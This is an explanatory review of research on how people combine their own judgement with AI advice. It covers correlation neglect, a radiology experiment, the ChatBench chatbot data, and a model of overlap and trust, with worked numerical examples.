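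In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and this habit raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. In the MIT model's terms, this disclosure tells people which of their own evidence the algorithm already has. In a third experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced errors by 34%.

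In the MIT model, even a Bayes-rational person uses fixed weights, because they apply to log-odds, which are already larger when her evidence in a case is stronger. Fixed weights would be a mistake if overlap varied from case to case, for instance if a radiologist had examined some patients but seen only the films of others. The model holds overlap constant within a task, so it does not account for this error.

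### Sending each case to the person or the AI

Learning to defer also avoids badly chosen weights, because it never combines the two judgements. A system decides case by case whether the AI or the person should answer, and it passes a case to the person if she is more likely than the AI to be right on cases of that kind. She does not see what the AI would have said, so she cannot count its evidence twice.

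Such a system could send the blurred X-rays to the radiologist and the sharp ones to the AI, so she would not have to notice for herself that the AI failed on blurred ones. It would need records of how well she and the AI had each read both kinds.

The disadvantage is that each decision uses only one member's evidence. In the earlier example, a person and an AI are each right 76.0% of the time and share no evidence. If the AI answers only when it is more than 76.0% sure, it passes about 48% of cases to the person, and overall accuracy is 82.1%. Pooling their evidence would give 84.1%. If the two had exactly the same evidence, the person would be just as unsure as the AI about the cases it passed on, so passing them on would gain nothing.

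Kong and colleagues' three-region map assigns one arrangement to a whole task, either the person alone, the AI alone, or the person with AI advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposed an AI that gives advice only in the cases where it is likely to help.

### Calibration is not enough

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied rules for combining the probabilities given by two calibrated forecasters without knowing how the forecasters are related. They called a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate forecaster. They proved that a reliable rule must always follow the same forecaster, except that it may follow the other when that one is completely certain.

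A sensible rule can fail. For example, suppose 130 of 260 patients have a fracture, and the radiologist and the AI each report the probability of a fracture as either 90% or 25%.

| Patients | Radiologist | AI | Patients with a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 25% | 90% | 0 |
| 150 | 25% | 25% | 40 |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives 100 patients a 90% chance of a fracture, and 90 of them have one. Alone, each correctly diagnoses 210 of the 260 patients, or 80.8%. When they disagree, a radiologist who treats the two reports as independent combines odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 3 into 3 to 1 and answers "fracture". She is wrong every time, so the team correctly diagnoses only 200 patients, or 76.9%. Someone with records of both sets of reports would see that none of the patients the radiologist and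 the AI disagree about has a fracture. Answering "no fracture" for those patients would raise accuracy to 84.6%.

In the MIT model, a team with even starting odds is never less accurate than its weaker member. The starting odds in this example are even, but the guarantee fails because the evidence does not follow the joint normal distribution that the model assumes. Evidence in a real hospital may not follow it either.

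The theorem shows that no rule that really combines two forecasters' predictions is safe in every setting, though many rules beat both forecasters in some. Amin and colleagues overstate the theorem when they say that, outside restrictive conditions, a combined prediction cannot be better than each forecaster's own. According to Peng and colleagues, a combiner can do better if the predictions are independent or if it has data on how the predictions and outcomes vary together. Overlap is a compact form of what such data would provide. If the evidence is jointly normal, an ideal combiner needs only the two capabilities and λ.

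### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split a human-AI team's loss in two to resolve a contradiction. A team that is less accurate than its AI seems to have relied on the AI too little, but researchers often find that most of the team's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The paper defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

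Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays, 50 sharp and 50 blurred (invented numbers). The AI is right on 45 of the sharp ones and 15 of the blurred ones, and the radiologist is right on the rest. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. Following it only on the sharp X-rays gives 80, so good judgement about when to follow the AI can add at most 20.

The radiologist actually follows the AI on 40 sharp films and 30 blurred ones, and gets 60 right. Someone who had to follow the AI 70 times, but chose the best cases for it, would get 72 right. The two losses, as shares of the possible gain, are:

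reliance loss = (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (72 − 60) / 20 = 0.6

The reliance loss comes from following the AI too often, and the discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, on questions from the US law school admission test, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI too often, but this explained little of the shortfall, which came almost entirely from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little over the AI alone, so it was a poor test of complementarity. These calculations treat the observed results as the true probabilities, which can exaggerate how well an ideal decision-maker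 would do, but a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

In Kong and colleagues' formulas, either bias can produce the same two losses, although they attribute the reliance loss to trust and the discrimination loss to awareness of overlap. For example, the radiologist has ten cues and her AI has five, four of them shared. She gives her total and the AI's equal weight if she ignores the overlap and has a trust of 1, or if she understands the overlap perfectly and has a trust of 3. With even starting odds, she would give the same answer for every patient either way, so each loss would be the same in both cases. A hospital that measured only these losses could not tell whether to teach her about overlap or to lower her trust.

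The 2024 method works whatever causes the mistakes, including inattention, and does not require normally distributed evidence. But it measures what people did with a particular AI. The MIT model can also predict what they would do with a different AI, provided their trust and awareness stay the same.

### What is new?

Clear mathematical frameworks for human-AI decisions existed well before 2026. In their February paper, Amin and colleagues name two specific innovations in the MIT model: the overlap coefficient, and a model of a person who neglects correlation when she uses an AI's advice.

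Researchers had already proposed measuring what an AI adds to a person's knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of information that complements a person's own, and reports that AIs with more complementary information improved teams more. *ComplLLM* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the first MIT paper, describes how to train language models to find such information. But the value of an AI's new information depends on both how much the AI knows and how much of that the person already knows. The MIT researchers treat these as two separate quantities, capability and overlap, so they can study what happens when only one changes.

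Economists had also described both biases. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, who found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight and failed to account for its correlation with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) deliberately avoided modelling how people reason. The MIT researchers instead turned the two biases into a decision rule and derived from it the thresholds at which advice starts to help and at which the AI starts to do better alone.

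Amin and colleagues add that earlier theories of combination and deferral lack their mechanism for explaining when it is best to withhold an AI's advice. Those theories already allowed for harmful advice. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor's average error is 0.75 alone and 0.79 with an AI whose own error is 0.50, because she relies on the AI where it is worse than she is. But Donahue and colleagues assume the weights she gives to the AI's advice and her own judgment, whereas the MIT model explains why a person would choose harmful weights and how much harm those weights do as the AI improves.

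The MIT model is precise because it leaves out many factors. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader framework that covers memory, attention, training and who is accountable for a decision. This framework can help a hospital decide which jobs to give an AI and which to keep for its staff, but it describes these factors in words and has no equation for the team's accuracy.

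## Do people really count shared evidence twice?

In laboratory tasks, most people at least partly double-count shared evidence, even after being told what the sources have in common. A simpler task or a short hint removes much of the error. There is less evidence on AI advice, and it comes mainly from an experiment with radiologists, whose answers looked more like those of people who ignore overlap than of people who allow for it. Amin and colleagues cite both lines of research to justify including this error, called correlation neglect, in their model.

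### A laboratory test

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each made an independent estimate. One group saw the four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D.

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others. In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the group with shared signals saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives B's estimate of 9, and the same steps give 10 for C and 0 for D. The best answer is the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because this gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

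In an earlier working paper with 140 participants, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) report that the median answer to this task was 7.95 in the group with independent signals and 9.2 in the group with shared signals. In each of ten such tasks, the median answer with shared signals fell between the correct answer and the answer a person would give if they ignored the sharing.

The researchers score each answer on a scale where the correct answer is 0 and complete neglect is 1, so 9.2 scores 0.68. Higher scores correspond roughly to lower awareness (α) in the MIT model. In the online appendix to the published article, Enke and Zimmermann report a median score of 0.68 for people with shared signals and 0.05 for people with independent ones.

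They also sorted the 94 people with shared signals into two types. About 17% gave nearly correct answers, and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79. Most people therefore showed less than the complete neglect that Kong and colleagues assume when deriving their thresholds. The model predicts less harm for people who allow for part of the overlap.

The experiment shows that people double-count shared evidence, but it doesn't show that advice does them more harm than good. The rules for the variance of an average imply that the four numbers are worth about 2.3 independent estimates to someone who completely neglects the overlap, and about three to someone with a score of 0.68. Both are better off than they would be with A's estimate alone.

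### What reduces the error

The participants had good reason to notice the sharing. Enke and Zimmermann's instructions included a diagram showing that A's estimate was part of all three averages. Before starting, participants had to calculate some of these averages correctly, for example 9 from estimates of 6 and 12.

Tripling the payment for accuracy made almost no difference, with a median score of 0.65. People had less trouble correcting distorted numbers than numbers that shared a source. In another version, the computers' estimates were independent, but the participants saw three of them multiplied by 1.5. For the task above, they saw 12, 13.5, 15 and 0, which average 10.1. Their median answer was 8.3, close to the correct 7.75, so most of them had undone the multiplication.

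Changes that drew attention to the sharing worked much better than money:

| Version of the task with shared signals | Median score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 |
| Triple payment | 0.65 |
| Hint to think carefully about what the averages imply | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' own estimates | 0.00 |
| Less complex task | 0.00 |

Some people still made the error, which the medians don't show. The average score fell less, from 0.62 to about 0.25 with the hint and 0.33 with the advice. But the results changed how the researchers explained the bias. In 2013 they attributed it to a limited understanding of correlation. According to the abstract of the published *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants had the necessary computational skills, but many approached the problem in the wrong way when it was moderately complex.

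Participants did not improve with practice. Their scores showed no downward trend over the ten tasks, although they received no feedback between tasks. The researchers also ran a market in which people traded assets whose value they had to estimate from the same signals. These traders learned the true value after every round, yet their median score was 0.69. A trader can learn how far off an estimate was without learning that double-counting caused the error.

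### Other tasks

People also neglect correlation when they choose investments. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave participants pairs of investment problems with the same attainable returns but different correlations between the assets. Participants invested very differently in the two problems of a pair, partly because they treated correlated assets as uncorrelated and partly because they tended to split their money equally.

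*Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, 2019) reports a similar result for school applications. Participants chose well when schools made independent decisions. But when all the schools ranked applicants the same way, so that a rejection from one made rejection from another more likely, participants applied too ambitiously and left out safe options.

Other results go against a general bias. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), people valued a lottery after seeing its results and those of another lottery. They knew whether the two were independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. The researchers did not find the kind of correlation neglect they were looking for, but valuations under negative correlation did not fit Bayesian reasoning.

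Whether people account for correlation also depends on how they learn about it. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that investors neglected correlation when they read a description of the possible returns, but took it into account when they drew sample returns for both assets together. A radiologist who has seen many cases in which she and an AI were wrong together might allow for overlap better than one who has only read about it.

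### Radiologists with an AI

The radiology study by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors is the closest test of the bias with a real AI. It first circulated as a working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). In the August 2026 version, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

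For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether to treat or follow up. They always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray.

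Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. To compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the AI, the researchers had 33 of them assess 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

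The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The patient's history did improve it, reducing the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4%.

The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, which moved their own probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. But losses on some patients cancelled out gains on others. The radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI.

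### How the researchers identified double-counting

Someone who used the AI's predictions correctly would not do worse, on average, when the AI was unsure. To explain why the radiologists did, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation much like the MIT model's:

log-odds with the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without the AI

The researchers calculated the AI's evidence in two ways. If a radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, its evidence is the amount by which the prediction differs, in log-odds, from the base rate. If she allows for overlap, its evidence is only what the prediction adds to her reading. The researchers estimated this addition with machine learning, using the panel's verdicts and the readings radiologists made without the AI.

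The version that treats the AI as independent fitted much better. It scored 3.25 on a measure of misfit, while two versions that allowed for the radiologist's own reading scored 29 and 32.

In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists therefore made a second error by giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its face value, while giving their own nearly full weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, and it corresponds to undertrust in the MIT model. In both models, underweighting alone cannot make advice harmful, so it does not explain the losses.

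Double-counting can, because it can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 70%, and the AI says 30%. Compared with the base rate, the AI's 30% is evidence for the condition. A radiologist who treated it as independent would raise her probability to 90%, or to 75% with the weights estimated in the experiment. But the AI has read the same X-ray. If it usually gives much more than 30% to patients she puts at 70%, its prediction is a reason to lower her estimate. (The figures for the patient are invented.)

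The MIT model contains the same effect. Suppose the radiologist has ten cues and the AI has five, four of which they share. If a Bayes-rational radiologist leans towards a fracture, she becomes less sure when the AI's total is less than two-fifths of hers, even if the AI also favours a fracture.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the losses occurred where double-counting would cause them. They divided the readings into three groups by comparing the AI's evidence at face value with what it added. The table shows how the AI changed the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

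| AI's evidence at face value | Share of readings | Observed | Predicted with underweighting only | Predicted with underweighting and double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

With underweighting alone, the model predicts that the AI would help in all three groups. Adding double-counting makes the predicted direction correct in each group, but the predicted effects are considerably smaller than the observed ones.

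This is good evidence that the radiologists did not allow properly for overlap, but it is indirect. The researchers could not see what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so they assumed that her stated probabilities captured everything relevant that she and the AI had both seen. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. They also compared ignoring her own reading with allowing for it fully, so the results do not give a value of α between 0 and 1. The results also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

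The experiment supports the MIT model's assumption that people count shared evidence twice better than it supports the model's prediction about when AI advice makes decisions worse. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the model predicts that advice from an AI more capable than the person will raise her accuracy, even if she ignores all the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. Most of these radiologists were less accurate than the AI, yet on average its advice did not make them more accurate. Uneven base rates may be part of the reason, since they make harm more likely in the model.

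### Deference and confirmation-seeking

Two other habits can produce similar data. People may give the AI too much weight out of deference, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. They may also seek confirmation, giving the AI more weight when it agrees with them than when it disagrees.

The table compares extreme forms of these habits in the wrist example, where the film gives odds of 3 to 1 for a fracture and the examination 4 to 1 against. The deferring radiologist adopts the AI's probability. The confirmation-seeking radiologist accepts the AI's evidence in full when it supports her view and ignores it otherwise. The percentages are probabilities of a fracture.

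| Evidence | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Correct answer | Double-counting | Deferring | Seeking confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have only the film | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| She has the film and the examination, the AI has the film | 43% | 75% | 43% | 69% | 75% | 43% |
| She has the examination, the AI has the film | 20% | 75% | 43% | 43% | 75% | 20% |

When the AI disagrees and has only evidence she already holds, double-counting and deference both lead her to change her answer to "fracture". To distinguish them, researchers could not rely on yes-or-no answers but could use her confidence when the AI agrees. Double-counting makes her more confident than either she or the AI was alone, whereas deference does not.

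Confirmation-seeking, like double-counting, makes people too sure when the AI agrees with them. But when the AI disagrees, confirmation-seeking makes them keep their answer even if the AI has new evidence that should change their minds, whereas double-counting makes them change answers they should have kept.

The clearest test is to give the person and the AI separate evidence. Double-counting then causes no error, while the other two habits still do. Enke and Zimmermann ran a test of this kind with a group that received independent signals, and the group's answers were nearly correct. The participants also had no opinion of their own about the container to confirm.

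The radiologists do not seem to have deferred to the AI, because they gave its predictions too little weight. There is some evidence against confirmation-seeking too, but it is harder to rule out. Radiologists who were confident that a condition was absent did worse when they saw the AI's prediction, which would not happen if they ignored every prediction that disagreed with them. But the equation gives the AI the same weight whether it agrees or disagrees with the radiologist, so it could miss a milder tendency to favour agreement.

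### Do people discount advice that repeats what they know?

A direct test would have to vary how much of the AI's evidence a person already has while keeping the AI equally accurate. Only people who understood the overlap would give the AI's advice less weight when they already had more of its evidence.

The radiology experiment varied the radiologists' information, but it did not do this. The patient's history gave them evidence that the AI lacked, but all of the AI's evidence still came from an X-ray they could see. In the MIT model's terms, the history raised the radiologists' capability and left the overlap unchanged.

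The product-demand experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong came closer to testing for double counting. People made smaller errors once they knew which information the algorithm used, so they had probably not allowed for the overlap properly before. But the disclosure changed only what they knew about the overlap.

People who give an AI's advice little weight are not necessarily discounting it for repeating what they already know. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, participants gave the recommendations too little weight. Their own judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated, so there was little repetition to discount. In the MIT model, this underweighting would count as undertrust.

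The paper also draws on an earlier experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people equivalent advice, telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The data suggest, though not conclusively, that the label made no difference. If so, findings about how people combine human opinions may also apply to AI advice.

Kong and colleagues try to separate awareness from trust by comparing how the same people use two chatbots with different amounts of overlap, but the overlap in their data is too low to estimate awareness precisely.

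## Does the model fit data from people working with chatbots?

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from one experiment, ChatBench. The results agree with the model's claim that a more capable AI is more likely to do best alone. The model's main claim is that advice repeating what a person already knows can make her less accurate. The results do not test this claim, because the estimated overlap between the advice and what people already knew is far below the level at which the model predicts harm.

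### The ChatBench experiment

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) examined whether an AI's score on a standard test predicts how well people do when they use it. They took 396 questions on physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics from MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose scores AI developers often report. For the main study, they recruited 650 US workers through the online platform Prolific and paid each $5 plus 10 cents per right answer. They randomly assigned each worker one subject and one chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta.

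Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. Before each question, she rated her confidence that she knew how to approach it. Workers in the "answer-first" group also answered each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat. They could ask the chatbot anything in their own words, but the website stopped them from copying and pasting the question.

To measure each AI's accuracy on its own, the researchers gave it the full text of every question 50 times. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right, and the last column is for the answer-first group.

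| Chatbot and subject | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral judgement | 73 | 72 | 78 |
| Llama, elementary mathematics | 81 | 88 | 90 |
| Llama, high school mathematics | 45 | 64 | 64 |
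| Llama, college mathematics | 40 | 41 | 48 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 62 | 73 |
| Llama, moral judgement | 79 | 49 | 74 |

GPT-4o alone was about 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but answer-first workers using GPT-4o were only about 5 points more accurate than those using Llama. Advice helped much more often than it hurt. After the chat, workers in this group corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

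People using GPT-4o usually did worse than GPT-4o alone, mainly because it had not given them the right answer in the chat. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 chats in which the worker gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 runs. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these chats, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Workers had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the AI needed. This problem cannot arise in the MIT model, where the AI's evidence reaches the person intact whatever they ask.

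*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people using the same two chatbots, apparently from the same experiment. It found that skill at working with an AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but not without it. The paper estimated the average gain at 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama, after adjusting for question difficulty and user ability.

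### From chats to log-odds

Kong and colleagues used only the answer-first group, because it let them compare each worker's answers with and without the AI on the same question. They matched 2,894 pairs of answers, then dropped 10 on two questions that nobody had answered correctly without the AI and 685 in which the chatbot had not given a definite answer. This left 2,199 pairs, 1,160 with GPT-4o and 1,039 with Llama, from 315 workers and 389 questions.

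The model needs the log-odds of the person and the AI in each case, but neither had reported a probability. For the workers, the researchers used the share of right answers at each level of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right when answering alone | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 28.7% | −0.91 |
| Somewhat confident | 56.9% | 0.28 |
| Very confident | 78.7% | 1.31 |

The researchers calculated the AI's log-odds from its accuracy over up to 50 runs on the same question. If it was right in 80% of runs, its log-odds were 1.39. An AI that was right every time would have infinite log-odds, so they capped accuracy at 99.5%, or 5.29 in log-odds, and set a floor at 0.5%. About 62% of the pairs were at one of these two limits.

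In the theory, log-odds measure support for "yes" over "no", but here they measure how likely the worker or the AI is to be right. The questions had four options, so the researchers treated the three wrong ones as a single outcome.

They estimated capability by taking the average log-odds when the worker or AI was right, subtracting the average when it was wrong, and halving the result. This gave about 0.39 for the workers, 1.64 for Llama and 2.02 for GPT-4o.

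### Which region was each chatbot in?

The AI raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points (95% confidence interval 19.1 to 23.5). The p-values in the table are from tests of whether the workers with the AI differed from the AI alone.

| Chatbot | Workers alone | AI | Workers with AI | p-value | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 60% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.002 | Automation |
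| Llama-3.1-8b | about 62% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.55 | Boundary of complementarity and automation |

The test compares only the cases where either the worker's final answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. With GPT-4o, only the worker was right in 51 cases and only the AI was right in 89. With Llama, the counts were 74 and 66.

The "AI" column shows how often the chatbot's answer in the conversation was right. This differs somewhat from the AI's accuracy alone, because workers chose what to ask and the researchers removed chats without a clear answer. The difference is large for Llama. Across all of ChatBench's questions, Llama averaged about 64% accuracy when it received the full text directly, while answer-first workers using it averaged about 73%, which puts Llama well inside the complementarity region. By the same measure, GPT-4o stays in the automation region, but its lead is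 about 8 points instead of 3.

An employer who wants to know whether an AI could replace its staff needs the direct measure, because no worker would be there to ask the question. The chat measure is better for judging whether workers used the AI's answers well. Kong and colleagues use the chat measure for both purposes.

### How two chatbots could separate awareness from trust

With only one AI, awareness of overlap (high α) and distrust (low β) can look the same, so Kong and colleagues compare similar workers using two AIs with different amounts of overlap.

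Suppose two AIs are exactly as capable as the workers, but one has an overlap of 0.1 and the other 0.8. Workers who understand the overlap and trust both AIs fully would give the first a weight of 0.91 and the second 0.56, a ratio of 1.64. Workers who ignore the overlap would give both the same weight, a ratio of 1. If workers trusted the AIs half as much, both weights would halve and the ratio would not change. The researchers can therefore estimate awareness from the ratio and then trust from the size of the weights.

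Each ChatBench worker used only one chatbot, so the comparison assumes that random assignment produced two similar groups. Kong and colleagues support this assumption in an appendix on departures from the theory, where they sort the cases by whether the worker had been right alone and whether the AI was right. Within these categories, the two groups were about equally likely to end up with the right answer (p = 0.92).

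A more serious difficulty is that both chatbots had so little overlap with the workers. The researchers' preferred estimates of this overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. With these overlaps and the estimated capabilities, the formulas give a ratio of about 1.02 for workers who are fully aware of the overlap and exactly 1 for workers who ignore it. The estimate of trust has a margin of error of more than 10%, so a 2% difference between two weights is far too small to detect. The researchers also warn that the raw weights for the two chatbots are on different scales, because more of GPT-4o's scores were at the cap.

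### The estimates of awareness and overlap

The researchers used two methods, which agree about trust but not about awareness or overlap.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (α) | 0.315 | 1 |
| Trust (β) | 0.285 | 0.254 |
| Overlap (λ), GPT-4o | 0.478 | 0.071 |
| Overlap (λ), Llama | 0.365 | 0.127 |

Both methods start with a logistic regression that estimates how the chance of a correct final answer depended on the worker's log-odds and the AI's. The first method searches for the values of α, β and the two overlaps that best reproduce the two regression weights for each chatbot. The second measures overlap separately, by checking whether the questions that were hard for workers were also hard for the AI, and then solves for α and β.

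The first method's overlap for GPT-4o is impossible under the model. With a capability of 2.02 and an overlap of 0.478, GPT-4o would share evidence worth 0.97 with workers whose own evidence was worth about 0.39 in total. The correlation between the two would be about 1.09, and a correlation cannot be greater than 1.

Kong and colleagues prefer the second method for overlap because it does not depend on how workers behaved. They acknowledge that the data do not determine awareness, but maintain that they can rule out complete neglect (α = 0), mainly because the first method fits 141 times worse when they fix α at 0. In the model, someone who ignores overlap always gives her own evidence a weight of 1. The first method's estimates imply weights of roughly 0.25 for workers with GPT-4o and 0.55 for workers with Llama, and the gaps between these weights and 1 account for nearly all of the worse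 fit.

But a simpler explanation for the low weights is that workers may be copying the chatbot's answers. If a worker does this every time, her own confidence has little to do with whether her final answer is right, so the regression gives it a weight near zero. Under the model, this would count as awareness of overlap, even if she had never thought about where the chatbot's answer came from.

The other evidence against complete neglect is also weak. The researchers note that the second method's overlaps were above zero in every resample of the data, but this shows only that the evidence overlapped, not that the workers knew it did. They also found that the strength of the AI's record on a question helped predict the final answer, even after they accounted for whether the worker and the AI were right. That result is borderline (p = 0.048), and workers could have produced it by judging how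 convincing the chatbot's reasoning was. The data are therefore compatible with any level of awareness, including none.

Overlap also varied by subject. The second method gave estimates of 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral judgement, and the order was the same for both chatbots. Kong and colleagues suggest that people and AIs solve mathematics problems by the same procedures but reason about moral questions in different ways.

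The choice of questions could also explain this pattern. The mathematics questions came from three levels, while the physics and moral questions each came from a single set. Both workers and AIs did much worse on the college mathematics questions than on the elementary ones. Mixing easy and hard questions would produce a positive estimate of overlap even if people and AIs used completely different methods. Estimating overlap separately for elementary, high school and college mathematics would show how much of the 0.20 remains.

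### Did workers trust the chatbots too little?

The estimate of trust is much more stable than the estimate of awareness. The first method gives a β of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers seem to have given the AI's evidence between a quarter and a third of the weight it deserved.

The estimate of β depends on the cap on the AI's log-odds. When the researchers lowered the cap from 99.9% to 98%, the estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.37. Fifty runs are too few to tell which cap is right, since an AI that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of answering correctly 50 times in a row. But all of these estimates are well below 1.

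A more basic problem is that the workers read one answer, perhaps with some reasoning, and could not know whether the chatbot would have given the same answer in all 50 runs or in only 30. The model assumes that the AI communicates the full strength of its evidence. If the chatbot did not, a worker could have given its answer too little weight without distrusting the chatbot.

The way workers phrased their questions could lower the estimate too. Suppose, using invented figures, that when asked directly, an AI always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, but in chats with workers it is right 95% of the time on the first group and 20% of the time on the second. A worker who accepted its answer every time would have a weight of only about 0.41 on the AI's log-odds, so she would appear to undertrust it.

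Simpler evidence also suggests that workers gave GPT-4o too little weight. When its answer differed from the one they had given alone, they adopted it about 70% of the time. The reported accuracies imply that when the two differed, GPT-4o's answer was right roughly 65 percentage points more often than the worker's. Workers would have done better to follow it more often, whatever the true value of β.

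Telling people how sure an AI is does not necessarily help them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment using questions from the US law school admission test, which the AI alone answered correctly 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and people who saw its predicted probabilities scored 47.0%. People who read an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, accepting 89.2% of the AI's right answers and avoiding 47.5% of its errors. The content of an explanation can evidently help people judge an answer in a way that a probability does not, so their trust is harder to describe with a single factor.

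### The simulated trust rule

Kong and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy workers could recover by better judging when to trust the chatbot. In cases where the worker's first answer differed from the chatbot's, they replaced the worker's final choice with one made by a rule. The rule uses the worker's confidence and the chatbot's record on that question to estimate the chance that each answer is right, then picks the likelier one. To keep the fitting and testing cases separate, they divided the data into five parts and tested the rule on each part after fitting it on the other four.

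| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule | 87.7% | about 78.1% |
| Change | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |
| Always accepting the chatbot's answer | 88.4% | 78.7% |

With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The paper's abstract says the rule recovered "almost nothing" with Llama, which understates the loss. In the body of the paper, Kong and colleagues say the workers outperformed the rule, probably because they could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule could not take into account. In ChatBench, workers were much more likely to correct Llama's mistakes than GPT-4o's, which supports this explanation.

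The last row of the table shows that accepting every answer would have beaten the rule with either chatbot. For GPT-4o, most of the 2.6 points therefore comes from following a strong AI more often rather than from judging better when to follow it. The workers could not have applied the rule themselves, since it uses the AI's record over 50 runs.

The rule also does not test the model's equations. It chooses between two finished answers, whereas in the model a person adds up evidence with weights that depend on α and β. The rule does not use the estimated overlap either. The 2.6 points are a reasonable estimate of what workers lost by relying too little on GPT-4o, but calculating them does not require the MIT model.

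### Has the model predicted anything?

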